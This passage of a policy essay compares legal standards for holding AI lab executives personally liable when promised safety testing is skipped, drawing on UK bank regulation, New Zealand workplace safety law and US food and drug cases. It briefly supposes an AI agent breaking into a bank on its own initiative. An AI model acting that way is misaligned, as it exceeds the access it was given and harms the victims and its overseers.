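| This model could break into hospital networks | Test results, a demonstration, an engineer's report | Probably not, since nobody had run the long exercises |
| The lab had skipped the long exercises | Schedules, messages | Yes, because he gave the order |

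Punishing people only if they knew a particular model was dangerous would work badly, because skipping tests keeps people from finding out, and the lab that tested least would have the best defence. It would be far easier to enforce a rule that required only that they knew about the skipped test. Such a rule would still give fair warning, since people usually know when they are breaking a promise to test.

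Lab leaders' public warnings prove only that they know AI can be dangerous. An executive who tells an interviewer that AI might one day escape human control has said nothing about whether his staff finished testing the model that went on sale last month. If courts treated such remarks as proof of guilty knowledge, the most candid executives would be easier to convict than rivals who kept quiet, and lawyers would quickly advise executives to stop giving such warnings.

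The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable*, comes close to saying that general knowledge of the danger is enough to justify punishment. He argues that the heads of AI companies know better than anyone that AI is potentially very dangerous, so they should face prison if they push ahead "without necessary safeguards" and cause a disaster. His examples are fairly ordinary disasters, such as an AI system hacking a city's traffic controls or falsifying data from a drug trial. He compares these executives to drunk drivers, whom the law punishes because they greatly increase the chance of an accident.

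But every sober driver also knows that cars kill people, and driving is legal. The law forbids driving with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood, 0.08 per cent in most American states, which the police can measure. Prosecutors generally don't have to prove that the driver knew he was over the limit, let alone that he expected to hit anyone. The comparison therefore supports banning specified shortcuts and requiring little or no proof of what the person knew about the danger. "Necessary safeguards" is too vague to serve as a standard like the alcohol limit, but a published promise to run three weeks of tests might be specific enough.

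General knowledge of the danger matters more once a drunk driver has killed someone. Since *People v. Watson* (1981), California prosecutors have been able to charge such a driver with murder if he knew that he was endangering life. Courts in the state now warn people convicted of drunk driving that it is extremely dangerous and that they could be charged with murder if they do it again and somebody dies. Prosecutors can later use the warning as evidence of what the driver knew. A regulator could do the same by warning named executives in writing that releasing a model without long intrusion exercises puts lives at risk. The head of product could then hardly claim that he took his colleague's reply as a complaint about scheduling.

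### Don Blankenship and the mine reports

Prosecutors did trace safety violations to a chief executive in the case of Don Blankenship, who ran the American coal company Massey Energy. In April 2010 an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Prosecutors charged Blankenship with conspiring to break mine safety rules and obstruct federal inspectors, and with lying to investors and the markets regulator about the company's attitude to safety, but not with causing the deaths.

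The evidence of what Blankenship knew was unusually good. Inspectors had found 549 violations at the mine in 2009 alone, and he received daily reports of the company's citations. In one message he told a manager that it was not the time to worry about ventilation. The jury also heard recordings he had made of his own office telephone calls. The former head of the subsidiary that ran the mine testified under an immunity deal that the company found it cheaper to pay fines than to prevent violations. But he told the defence that he and Blankenship had never agreed to break the law.

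In December 2015 the jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards, which was only a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of everything else. The judge imposed the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine. The charges together had carried up to 30 years, mostly for the alleged lies to investors and the regulator. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2017 and approved the trial judge's instruction that reckless disregard of the safety rules could count as wilfulness, so even this well-documented case did not require proof of actual knowledge.

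Much of that evidence would be missing at an AI lab. Coal mines have detailed federal safety standards and inspectors who write a citation for each breach, so Blankenship could read official notice of violations every day. Nobody outside the lab told the head of product that a week of testing was too short. Internal warnings could fill part of the gap if staff put them in writing and the lab had made clear commitments in its own framework. Blankenship also taped himself, which investigators can't count on other executives to do. Charging a conspiracy to break the rules would still carry over well, because it let prosecutors avoid having to prove that Blankenship foresaw the explosion.

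### Calls for personal liability in 2026

Giorgos Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that company fines are just another business expense and that individuals should face consequences for certain decisions. He co-founded the hair-supplement company Nutrafol and has investments in Anthropic, xAI, the computing company Positron AI and the science company Lila. His call for these companies' leaders to face personal risk is more notable because he stands to gain if the companies prosper, although he also thinks that accountability would build the trust they need to succeed.

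Tsetis would reserve penalties for leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore their safety teams' warnings, underfund those teams, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Most of this conduct fits a knowledge standard, but underfunding does not always. A chief executive can underfund a safety team because he has never understood what it does, and a prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would then lose.

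Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed much heavier penalties. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives a maximum of 20 years in prison for people who attempt to violate or circumvent the bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. An attempt normally requires intent, so someone who read only the summary might think the bill sets a strict knowledge standard.

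The bill itself is broader, with criminal penalties for reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), which opposes it. American courts tend to add a knowledge requirement when a statute with severe penalties doesn't specify a mental state, but they have much less room to do that if Congress has expressly chosen recklessness. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man with an illegal machine gun was guilty only if he knew that it could fire automatically, partly because he faced up to ten years in prison.

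Reason also objects that the bill gives people poor warning of what it forbids. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "precursor" trait, meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. One listed trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors have said today's models already have. An engineer at a leading lab who heard them say so and kept doing ordinary work might therefore be reckless, and because the bill forbids so many kinds of act, junior staff would have little protection. The bill also targets a different wrong from the safety shortcut, since whether a lab commits the crime depends on the kind of system it works on, not on whether it ran the tests it promised.

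Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised another difficulty in testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September about AI agents that hack into computers. He saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard for human perpetrators, could limit hacking laws and other laws in some cases, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, preferred a bill that would make AI firms liable for reckless design.

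Better records would not solve Ohm's problem. If an AI agent breaks into a bank on its own initiative, a complete record may only confirm that no human meant it to. In the hospital case, the gang had criminal intent but the lab's staff did not. Strict liability would remove the need to prove intent, but Congress could instead require proof of a culpable state of mind about the safety shortcut rather than the resulting crime.

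### The reward for not being told

A lab leader who can go to prison only for what he knows has a reason to know less. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, found that many people avoid learning how their choices affect others even when little is at stake. Students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or they could each get $5. When they could see both sets of payments, 74 per cent chose the even split. In another version, students saw only their own payments but could click a button, at no cost, to see the stranger's. About 44 per cent never clicked, and among students whose higher payment did leave the stranger with less, only 38 per cent chose the even split. The groups were small, and none of the students had a job that required them to click. A lab executive's job does require him to find out about risks, but he also has far more than a dollar to gain by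 not knowing.

Tsetis reports the opposite effect from his years at Nutrafol, where personal liability made him want to hear about problems early. But under American food and drug law, which covers supplements, courts can convict a responsible officer without proof that the officer knew of the violation. Ignorance is dangerous under that rule, so a sensible executive looks for bad news. His experience is good evidence for a stricter standard than the one most of his article describes, but we can learn little from it about how executives would behave if ignorance were a defence.

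Defenders of the knowledge standard can reply that wilful blindness covers people who deliberately avoid learning the facts, and it does cover crude attempts. An executive who hears that a test has gone badly, and tells the team to keep the details out of writing and away from him, meets both requirements of *Global-Tech*. Such evasion can also create evidence, since the people he tells to keep quiet may later testify.

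The reply is much weaker against someone who arranged his ignorance in advance. Suppose the chief executive decided, before anyone began training the model, that he would read one-page summaries and never raw test results. He has avoided learning a great deal without suspecting any particular fact. To prove wilful blindness, a prosecutor would have to show that he later came to believe a particular summary probably concealed a failed or missing test. The release committee could use the same defence. Its members read a line about further testing after launch and asked no questions. They may have done their job poorly, but they were not wilfully blind unless that line made them think the lab had probably skipped something important.

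## The case for a duty on named senior people to take reasonable steps

Under a reasonable-steps standard, the committee's members could be liable for not asking questions, even if nobody proves what they suspected. The standard applies to a person in charge of an area who did not do what a competent person in that post would have done to prevent the failure. A competent committee member who read that further testing would follow the launch would have asked which tests remained and why they could wait.

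The standard is most useful when legislators attach it to a post before anything goes wrong. Suppose the lab had told a regulator in January that the head of product was responsible for testing before release. After the hospital attack, investigators would start by asking him what he had done to make sure the lab ran the tests it had promised. He ordered the cut himself, so he would have little defence. His defence would be nearly as weak if a subordinate had cut the tests and he had never checked.

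A written duty also covers people who did nothing. If the chief executive's post included overseeing the head of product, he had a duty to act when the warning arrived.

Hart wanted people to be able to avoid liability by choosing well, and this duty mostly lets them. A senior manager accepts the post knowing what it covers, and can comply by doing the job competently. A manager who took every sensible precaution is not liable, even if people die. Ignorance no longer protects managers, because one who should have asked is as liable as one who asked and ignored the answer.

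### What the regulator must prove

British banks have worked under such a duty since 2016. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, a parliamentary commission complained that nobody could tell which senior people were responsible for what. Parliament responded with the senior managers regime, which requires banks to get a regulator's approval for each senior appointment. The bank must submit a statement of the areas the person will manage, update it when those areas change significantly, and keep a map of who is responsible for what across the firm. HM Treasury's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2015) estimated that about 340 banks and large investment firms would have 3,100 senior managers, or roughly nine each.

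Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) focuses on how firms treat customers and markets, while the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, focuses on whether firms are safe and sound. They can act against a senior manager on three grounds.

| Ground | What the regulator must prove |
|---|---|
| Conduct rules | The manager's own conduct fell below the rules for their post |
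| Knowing involvement | The manager was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach |
| Duty of responsibility | The firm broke a requirement in the manager's area, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it |

The duty of responsibility is the newest of these. According to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), the regulator must prove that the firm committed a breach, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take reasonable steps. It only has to show that each is more likely than not.

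A manager can even dispute that the bank broke a rule. A court or tribunal's earlier finding against the bank does not bind a manager who took no part in that case. A similar duty in AI would therefore need clear rules for labs, such as California's requirement that a large developer follow its own framework.

To decide who was responsible for an activity, the FCA starts with the written statement but also looks at minutes, emails, telephone recordings and organisation charts to see who actually ran it. A lab could not easily protect its chief executive by naming somebody else in the statement if messages showed that the chief executive was giving the orders.

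### What counts as a reasonable step

The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, a chapter of its enforcement manual, compares the manager with a competent one "at that time", in the same position and with the same responsibilities. It lists 18 considerations, most of which describe ordinary good management. For example, a manager who suspects a problem should deal with it promptly, and one who is not an expert should get an adequate explanation and, where appropriate, an independent opinion. The FCA also looks for weak monitoring of highly profitable business, where a manager may least want to find a problem.

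It considers how long the manager had been in the job and whether their predecessor handed over properly. A head of evaluations who started a week before the launch would have a reasonable defence to most of the charges, but her predecessor might have to explain why nobody told her successor about the missing tests.

Managers may delegate when it is reasonable, but they must choose someone with enough skill, seniority and capacity, oversee that person effectively, and keep an adequate understanding of the subject themselves. If they meet these conditions, the FCA will not discipline them simply because something went wrong in their area. In the hospital case, the chief executive could reasonably have left the details of testing to somebody else. But he chose a man who also had a launch date to meet, and he never followed up a warning in his own inbox.

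Managers who take part in a collective decision must inform themselves beforehand and contribute with reasonable care. This removes much of the problem of many hands, because each committee member is responsible for their own preparation and nobody has to work out whose vote was decisive. A reviewer who skimmed the evaluation breaches the duty whether the vote was 7–0 or 4–3, but one who studied it properly and reached a reasonable conclusion does not, even if the conclusion was wrong.

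### Who has to prove it

Parliament originally put the burden of proof on the manager. Under a 2013 act, a senior manager would be liable for a breach in their area unless they could show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The government dropped this reversal in October 2015, five months before the regime was due to begin. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* moved the burden to the regulators, and the duty took effect in that form on 10 May 2016, so the reversed burden never applied to any manager.

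The House of Lords debated the change at length. In November 2015, Lord McFall, a member of the commission that had recommended the reversal, defended it (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill Debate*, 2015). He recalled UBS executives telling the commission they had learned from the Bloomberg newswire that one of their traders had lost more than $2 billion. He said the regulator had looked into the affair, but "the trail went cold".

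Lord Sharkey addressed the point about evidence a month later, in Parallel Parliament's *Bank of England and Financial Services Bill* (2015). Banks hold the emails and minutes and can afford long legal defences, while the regulator is short of money and staff. He thought managers who had acted properly should produce the records to show it, since the regulator might never get them from the bank.

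Lord Gold and Lord Hunt opposed reversing the burden of proof, mainly because of the presumption of innocence. Gold called the reversal lazy and wanted regulators to have better powers to find evidence. Sharkey replied that British law already reversed the burden in many places, including the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires an employer accused of a crime to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The bankers faced fines and bans rather than prison, so the presumption of innocence was a weaker objection than it would have been in a criminal trial.

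The reversal also drew practical objections. Lord Garel-Jones had heard that many foreign bankers would refuse to work in London. The Treasury thought it disproportionate for small firms, including credit unions that often rely on volunteer managers. Sharkey replied to the Treasury that small firms could be exempted and the rule kept for large ones, which seems right. American AI laws already reserve their heaviest duties for the largest developers.

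The main disagreement was about why earlier cases had failed. Lord Turnbull thought responsibilities had been unclear, and that the new statements would fix this whether or not the burden of proof was reversed. Sharkey thought responsibilities had been clear enough at the top, but that the cases had lacked proof of what people had known and done. Both sides could draw on Tracey McDermott, who had run enforcement at the FCA. According to McFall, she blamed the lack of a sufficient organisation chart in the UBS case, while Sharkey quoted her as blaming, above all, the standard of evidence.

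Simon Morris, a lawyer quoted in CMS Law-Now's *Senior managers and certification regime* (2015), called the government's decision to drop the reversed burden of proof an astonishing U-turn, but doubted that the measure would ever have made much difference. A deputy governor of the Bank of England took a similar view, according to Kingsley Napley (2015), although McDermott allowed that the presumption "could have been helpful".

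Morris is right about cases with good records. If emails show what a manager did, the court can decide whether it was enough, and the burden of proof hardly matters. But it matters a great deal when records are missing, for instance if the chief executive describes a reassuring phone call that the head of evaluations does not remember.

A reversed burden would give lab executives a strong reason to write things down. It would be harsh on anyone who had left the lab, though, because the lab would hold the messages they needed to defend themselves and might prefer that they take the blame. A legislator trying this would have to give former managers a right to those messages.

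### Carlos Abarca and the supplier's letter

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved to a new computer platform over the weekend of 20–22 April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed, along with branch systems. The bank did not return to normal until December.

Carlos Abarca was TSB's chief information officer. His statement of responsibilities included designing and managing the migration. He was also responsible for the bank's dealings with SABIS, a technology company in the same group that was building the platform and would run it. SABIS relied on 85 suppliers and considered four of them critical.

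The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes the assurance that Abarca accepted. Asked for "comfort" about the platform, SABIS wrote to him on 5 April that a few tests remained but it expected no cause for concern. Three of the four critical suppliers had confirmed that they were ready, but SABIS had asked them only the day before. The fourth confirmed on 10 April. Nearly all these assurances came with caveats about unfinished tasks or tests.

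On 17 April Abarca told the board, in a single paragraph, that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied its confirmation "can be relied upon". When the board considered the move the next day, it had a 972-page memorandum that contained his paragraph but not SABIS's letter.

The PRA concluded that the letter was partly a statement of good intentions and that Abarca had relied on it too heavily. SABIS finished the outstanding tests on 17 April, but Abarca never asked for an updated letter or checked whether SABIS had looked critically at what its own suppliers told it. TSB had already moved a few services to the new platform, including its mobile app and cash machines, and they had had problems. Abarca should have responded to those problems by making sure that the bank formally reassessed SABIS.

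The PRA did not find that he had broken the rules deliberately or recklessly, or that he had been dishonest. He had helped postpone the migration from November 2017, and the PRA accepted that he had never meant to migrate before the bank was ready. If the PRA had needed to prove knowledge, it would probably have had no case.

He earned about £777,000 a year. The PRA set the fine at 15 per cent of that, or £116,600, then cut it by 30 per cent to £81,620 because he settled. The PRA and the FCA had already fined TSB £48.65 million, nearly 600 times as much, and the bank had paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to the Bank of England.

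The PRA's case against Abarca relied on a conduct rule that requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The case therefore did not test the duty of responsibility, although the two requirements are much the same. Because he settled, no tribunal decided whether a competent manager could have trusted the letter. The technical faults were mostly in configuration, capacity and coding, and a better letter might not have exposed them. The PRA held that his failings contributed significantly to the disruption, but it could have found a breach of the rule without proving that.

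The summary that the lab's release committee read had the same defect as SABIS's letter, because it promised future testing instead of giving a result. But a regulator could hardly treat the two cases alike. The PRA had detailed rules on suppliers, and its published guidance listed poor monitoring of a supplier as an example of what could make a senior manager answerable. Lab executives have no comparable guidance, and safety practice in their field is much less settled.

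### Investigations, penalties and the latest reform

Cases like Abarca's are rare. Sheen reports in *SM&CR sparks just one enforcement action in nearly five years* that the regime produced 34 FCA investigations and one successful enforcement action in that time. On 27 April 2022 the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers, which led Macfarlanes, in *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime*, to expect more fines within two years.

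More recent figures cover everyone the FCA pursues, including people suspected of ordinary financial crime. AML Intelligence reports that the FCA had 127 open operations involving 218 individuals and 108 firms on 31 March 2026. In the year to that date, the FCA issued 30 final notices, secured 17 criminal convictions and imposed fines of more than £129 million, according to its *Enforcement data*.

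Reports differ on how often the FCA pursues individuals alone. AML Intelligence puts the share at fewer than 1 per cent of new matters. But FIN.'s *FCA publishes inaugural Enforcement Watch* (2026), which summarises the regulator's own newsletter, gives 6 of the 23 operations opened between June and December 2025, or about 26 per cent. Unless the two sources count different things, the second figure is safer. Neither figure shows how many of these people were senior managers.

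On 22 October 2026, regulators proposed to lighten the regime by abolishing its certification scheme, under which firms must vet less senior staff every year. About 139,000 people would no longer need certificates, and the FCA estimates that its proposals could save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Recamara's *FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (2026) reports that the plans would also reduce the number of senior appointments that need approval. Firms would only have to notify the regulator of some appointments, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear this could let in the wrong people.

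These changes affect who needs vetting before taking a job and leave unchanged what a regulator must later prove against a senior manager. They suggest that a legislator copying the regime for AI labs should start with the senior posts. Administering the regime for nine or ten named people per lab would cost little, whereas annual certificates for every engineer probably would not be worth the money.

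### The port chief executive

Workplace safety law imposes a similar duty and enforces it through the criminal courts. New Zealand's Health and Safety at Work Act 2015 requires a company's officers, including its directors and chief executive, to exercise due diligence to ensure the company meets its safety duties. They must take reasonable steps to understand the hazards of the business, provide suitable resources and procedures, and verify that people use them.

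In August 2020 a falling container killed Pala'amo Kalati, a stevedore working a night shift at the port of Auckland. The regulator prosecuted the port company and its chief executive, Tony Gibson. In *Maritime New Zealand v Gibson* (2024), a District Court judge convicted Gibson of failing to exercise due diligence. The port had rules about keeping workers away from operating cranes, but Gibson had not done enough to make sure that the rules were clear and that supervisors monitored whether workers followed them. He needed a reliable way to find out how people actually worked, not just what was in the manuals, though the judge did not expect the head of a large company to patrol the wharf.

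The court fined Gibson NZ$130,000 and ordered him to pay NZ$60,000 in costs. It fined the company, which had pleaded guilty, NZ$561,000. Gibson's fine was nearly a quarter of the company's, while Abarca's was less than a five-hundredth of his bank's. Gibson appealed to the High Court. The judgment does not bind other courts because it is a District Court decision.

The prosecutor had to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, with no reversal of the burden of proof. A reasonable-steps duty can therefore lead to a conviction even under the highest standard of proof, at least where the danger is familiar. Everybody at a port knows that a falling container can kill someone, and the company could have learned from earlier fatal accidents. A prosecutor would find it harder to prove what a competent AI executive should have done about an ability that no model had a year earlier.

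The requirement to verify would be much easier to apply to AI labs. Under New Zealand's rule, a chief executive who read only one-page summaries would have to explain how he knew his staff were running the tests described in the lab's framework.

### Proposals for AI developers

No legislator seems to have proposed a full senior managers regime for AI developers. The closest British proposal is a private member's bill that Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced in the House of Lords in March 2025. It would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to appoint a responsible AI officer, but it has nothing like the system of approvals and individual statements that applies to banks.

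Under the existing regime, a bank executive whose department depends on an AI lab's model must oversee the lab as a supplier, much as Abarca should have overseen SABIS. The regime doesn't cover the lab's own executives, because it applies only to people who run financial firms.

In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable when those agents break into computers (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Supporters at a Senate hearing argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

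Hawley described his plan at that hearing as liability for reckless design. If recklessness is the test for developers, a prosecutor would have to prove considerably more than a British regulator has to prove against a bank manager, and developers would again benefit from not looking for risks.

The developer of an AI agent is also usually a company, so a law aimed at "developers" would ordinarily apply to an executive only if they took part in the offence or helped others commit it. The head of product might be liable because he gave an order, but the chief executive who ignored a message probably would not be. To cover people like him, Congress could require each developer to name an officer responsible for the security of its agents, and penalise that officer for failing to take reasonable steps.

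### Hindsight and box-ticking

Critics of the standard worry that any skipped precaution will look careless after four people have died. The FCA says it judges managers by what was reasonable at the time, but that may not be enough. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, 24 per cent of people deciding in advance whether a city should pay for flood precautions thought them necessary. Among those told that the city had decided not to pay and that a flood had followed, 57 per cent found the decision negligent. Telling people to guard against hindsight made little difference.

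Warnings that predate the harm are a better protection against hindsight. In January 2018 TSB's risk staff warned that an April migration would depart from three of the principles the bank had adopted to limit the danger. They had said the previous autumn that the bank could not see all the risks in SABIS's services. These points clearly deserved an answer at the time. The head of evaluations' reply would serve the same purpose in the hospital case. The objection is much stronger where a lab ran every test it had planned, nobody raised a concern, and the model still surprised everyone.

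A regulator can avoid the problem by acting before any harm occurs. If it found in June that the lab had skipped two weeks of promised tests, it could judge the head of product without knowing about the hospital.

The other common objection is that managers will spend their time collecting documents to protect themselves. In 2015 the government argued that senior people were already spending more time and money on reducing their personal risk because they expected a reversed burden of proof. Sharkey replied that this was the whole purpose. His reply holds only if the steps managers take to protect themselves also protect the public.

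TSB had extensive paperwork, including a grid of assurance questions, an electronic archive of the answers, and more than 40 reports from outside consultants. Every executive responsible for a business area signed a statement that the area was ready, and the statements were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph about SABIS. The paperwork did little to help the customers who could not use their accounts, so critics of box-ticking have a point.

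The paperwork did little to protect Abarca either, because the PRA read the letter his paragraph was based on and asked what he had done to check it. A lab executive with a duty to take reasonable steps would still have to show the regulator what they had done, even if they had signed nothing because his case made that seem safer. Signing nothing would work under a rule that punished only false assurances.

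## The case for liability by position, without proof of personal fault

Under a reasonable-steps standard, someone still has to prove that a manager fell short of competent practice. Liability by position requires proof only that the firm broke a rule and that the defendant's post gave them the power to prevent it, whatever they knew and however carefully they worked. In the hospital case, the prosecutor would have to prove that the lab had promised three weeks of testing and run only one, and that the chief executive could have delayed the release, but it would hardly matter whether he had opened the message from the head of evaluations.

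Somebody has to bear the risk that a safety measure fails, and the patients are the worst people to bear it. They did not choose the model, could not inspect it, and could not have known that its makers had cut a test. The chief executive could have found out by asking. He also took the job voluntarily and can leave if he thinks the risk is too great.

The rule also means that prosecutors do not have to prove who knew what. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that no single person at a company may intend or foresee the harm that an AI agent does. Liability based on power avoids that difficulty and does not reward executives for staying ignorant.

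Liability by position may suit a young field particularly well. If nobody can yet say how much testing a competent lab would do, a court applying a reasonable-steps standard has to guess. Under liability by position, the executive who is liable for any failure has to work out how much testing is needed, and he has much better information than a judge.

### A drug wholesaler and a supermarket president

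American courts have applied a rule of this kind to food and drugs for more than 80 years, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Petrin's critique of the doctrine, *Circumscribing the "Prosecutor's Ticket to Tag the Elite"* (2012), explains that it covers people who control a business's policies or activities and fail to prevent certain offences by subordinates, even if they didn't know about the offences.

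Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo, New York, that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Prosecutors charged him and the company with shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs. The jury convicted him but could not agree about the company. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Justice Frankfurter, writing for the majority, accepted that the law could be hard on someone who was unaware of any wrongdoing. But he said Congress had preferred to put that hardship on people who could at least inform themselves, rather than on members of the public who were "wholly helpless".

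Frankfurter refused to define which employees were responsible, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. The four dissenters objected that guilt is personal and that people need a clear warning before the state convicts them. They also pointed out that Congress had considered and dropped a clause covering officers who "authorized, ordered, or did" the forbidden act. In the hospital case, such a clause would cover the head of product but probably not a chief executive who merely failed to reply.

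The leading case came in 1975. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at a Baltimore warehouse and found mouse droppings in the meat room and a hole gnawed in a bale of Jello. The FDA wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March the Baltimore warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents.

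Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. After the January letter, a vice president told him that the head of the Baltimore division was already investigating, and Park did not think he could have done anything more constructive. But he admitted that the company's system "wasn't working perfectly" and that he was responsible for the results. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

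An appeals court overturned the conviction because the jury might have thought it could convict Park without finding that he had done anything wrong. The Supreme Court restored it by six votes to three. According to Chief Justice Burger (1975), in *United States v. Park*, the government had to prove three things:

- The company violated the food and drug statute.
- The defendant's position gave him responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly.
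- He failed to do so.

An officer can argue in his defense that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, but the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he did have the power. Under the doctrine, prosecutors therefore have much less to prove than usual, but they still bear the burden of proof, and the standard is no lower.

### How close the doctrine comes to negligence

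Burger wrote that officers owe "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but that the statute does not require the "objectively impossible". He also held that the jury could hear about the 1970 letter because it showed that Park knew he could not safely rely on his subordinates, which suggests that Park's position was not all that mattered.

Justice Stewart agreed with Burger's standard, which he called "the language of negligence," but dissented because the jury had never heard it. The trial judge had told jurors to convict Park if he had a "responsible relation" to the situation, which Stewart thought amounted to telling them to find him guilty if they thought he was guilty.

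Lawyers still disagree about what the Court decided, and the law review article *The New Park Doctrine* sets out the arguments for each reading. Drug and Device Law Blog (2021) treats the case as imposing strict liability and cites a 1991 appeals court's remark that a subordinate's negligence or wilfulness counts as the officer's own. Lerner (2017), in *The Trial of Joseph Dotterweich*, describes that earlier prosecution as applying strict liability twice, because neither the sale of the drugs nor the officer's connection to it required fault. Brickey (1982), in *Criminal Liability of Corporate Officers for Strict Liability Offenses*, argued that prosecutors still have to prove an act or omission and a causal link, and that these requirements and the FDA's enforcement policy should ease fears of unfairness.

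The two readings give different results when a precaution was possible but no competent officer would have taken it. Suppose a software fault drops the long exercises from a lab's test schedule. The lab has three independent checks, each of which catches 95 per cent of such faults, so only one fault in 8,000 gets past all three, and this one does. The chief executive could have found it by spending a fortnight comparing the logs with the lab's framework, but no competent chief executive would have done that. A court would acquit him under a negligence rule but could convict him under strict liability.

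Park was in a different position, because the FDA had already warned him about another warehouse. Prosecutors are also more likely to target careless defendants, since juries convict them more readily. In practice, the doctrine works mostly as a form of negligence that is easier to prove. Once the prosecutor has shown the violation and the defendant's power to prevent it, the jury can infer that he was careless. That inference is fair when a lab skips a test it had promised, because a competent executive would normally notice, but it is much weaker when the lab ran every test.

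### Three months in prison over contaminated eggs

In 2010 FDA officials promised to resume using the doctrine, apparently because they thought fines had failed to deter companies (Jaensch, *WLF Cautions FDA Regarding Park Doctrine*, 2010). That summer, investigators traced a salmonella outbreak to Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens. Jack DeCoster owned it, and his son Peter was chief operating officer.

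Since 2006, some tests of the company's hens and barns had found salmonella, and positive results had become more frequent. The company tested its eggs only once before a federal rule took effect in July 2010, and that test, in April 2009, found no salmonella. The company stated in its safety plan that it tested its flocks, but it never did. Federal health officials estimated that about 56,000 people fell ill.

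Both DeCosters pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible officers. The government accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge fined each $100,000 and sentenced each to three months in prison, and an appeals court upheld the sentences by two votes to one.

In the appeal, *United States v. DeCoster*, Judge Murphy (2016) held that the offence did not require knowledge, that three months was a relatively short sentence, and that a misdemeanour conviction would not gravely damage the DeCosters' reputations. She also found that they had been negligent. Judge Gruender agreed with the result only because of that negligence, which he thought *Park* required. Judge Beam, dissenting, would not have allowed prison without a guilty mind, and doubted that the DeCosters had even been negligent. He noted that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison.

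The decision is weak authority for imprisoning a blameless officer, since two of the three judges saw serious constitutional problems with that. It also shows how a court can consider fault at sentencing under a lower standard of proof than a conviction requires. The DeCosters had agreed that the judge could sentence them on facts that were more likely than not, so the negligence that justified their imprisonment never had to be proved beyond reasonable doubt.

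A lab that publishes a testing plan and ignores it would look a lot like Quality Egg. But the DeCosters had already eliminated salmonella from their Maine farms by following consultants' advice, so they knew of measures that worked. When an AI model has a new ability, lab executives may have no proven measures to follow.

### Who has the power to stop a release

The doctrine mostly applies to statutes that protect public health and welfare. The law firm Hogan Lovells expects prosecutors to use it against food and drug executives whose companies rely on AI, but a legislature would have to extend it to the release of AI models. If one did, the liability of each person in the hospital case might be as follows.

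| Person | Power over the release | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer who opened the model to the public | Carried out a decision that others had made | Not liable |
| Head of evaluations | Could warn, but not delay the launch | Not liable |
| Head of product | Decided how long the tests would run | Liable |
| Member of the release committee | One vote among several | Unclear |
| Chief executive | Could stop the launch at any time | Liable, even if he never read the warning |

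The head of evaluations avoids liability only because she has no power to block a release. If the lab gave her a veto, she would become liable for releases she failed to stop, so a sensible person might prefer to remain an adviser. This is less of a problem if she is liable only for skipped tests, because she could protect herself by refusing to approve any release with tests missing. If she also had to answer for dangers that full testing might miss, she would have reason to veto almost everything.

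The chief executive can stop any of the lab's work but sees little of what his staff do. Burger wrote in a footnote that even if a president could not control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might still be able to keep 16 warehouses clean. A lab's major releases are more like the warehouses, because there are few enough for the chief executive to ask each time whether staff have finished the promised tests. He could more plausibly say he was powerless to stop an engineer from switching off a misuse filter for an afternoon.

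Liability by position is harder to apply to committee members. If a release needs a majority, no member can block it alone, so each could claim to be powerless. Legislators could avoid this by giving one member a veto, or by making everyone who votes for a release liable for it.

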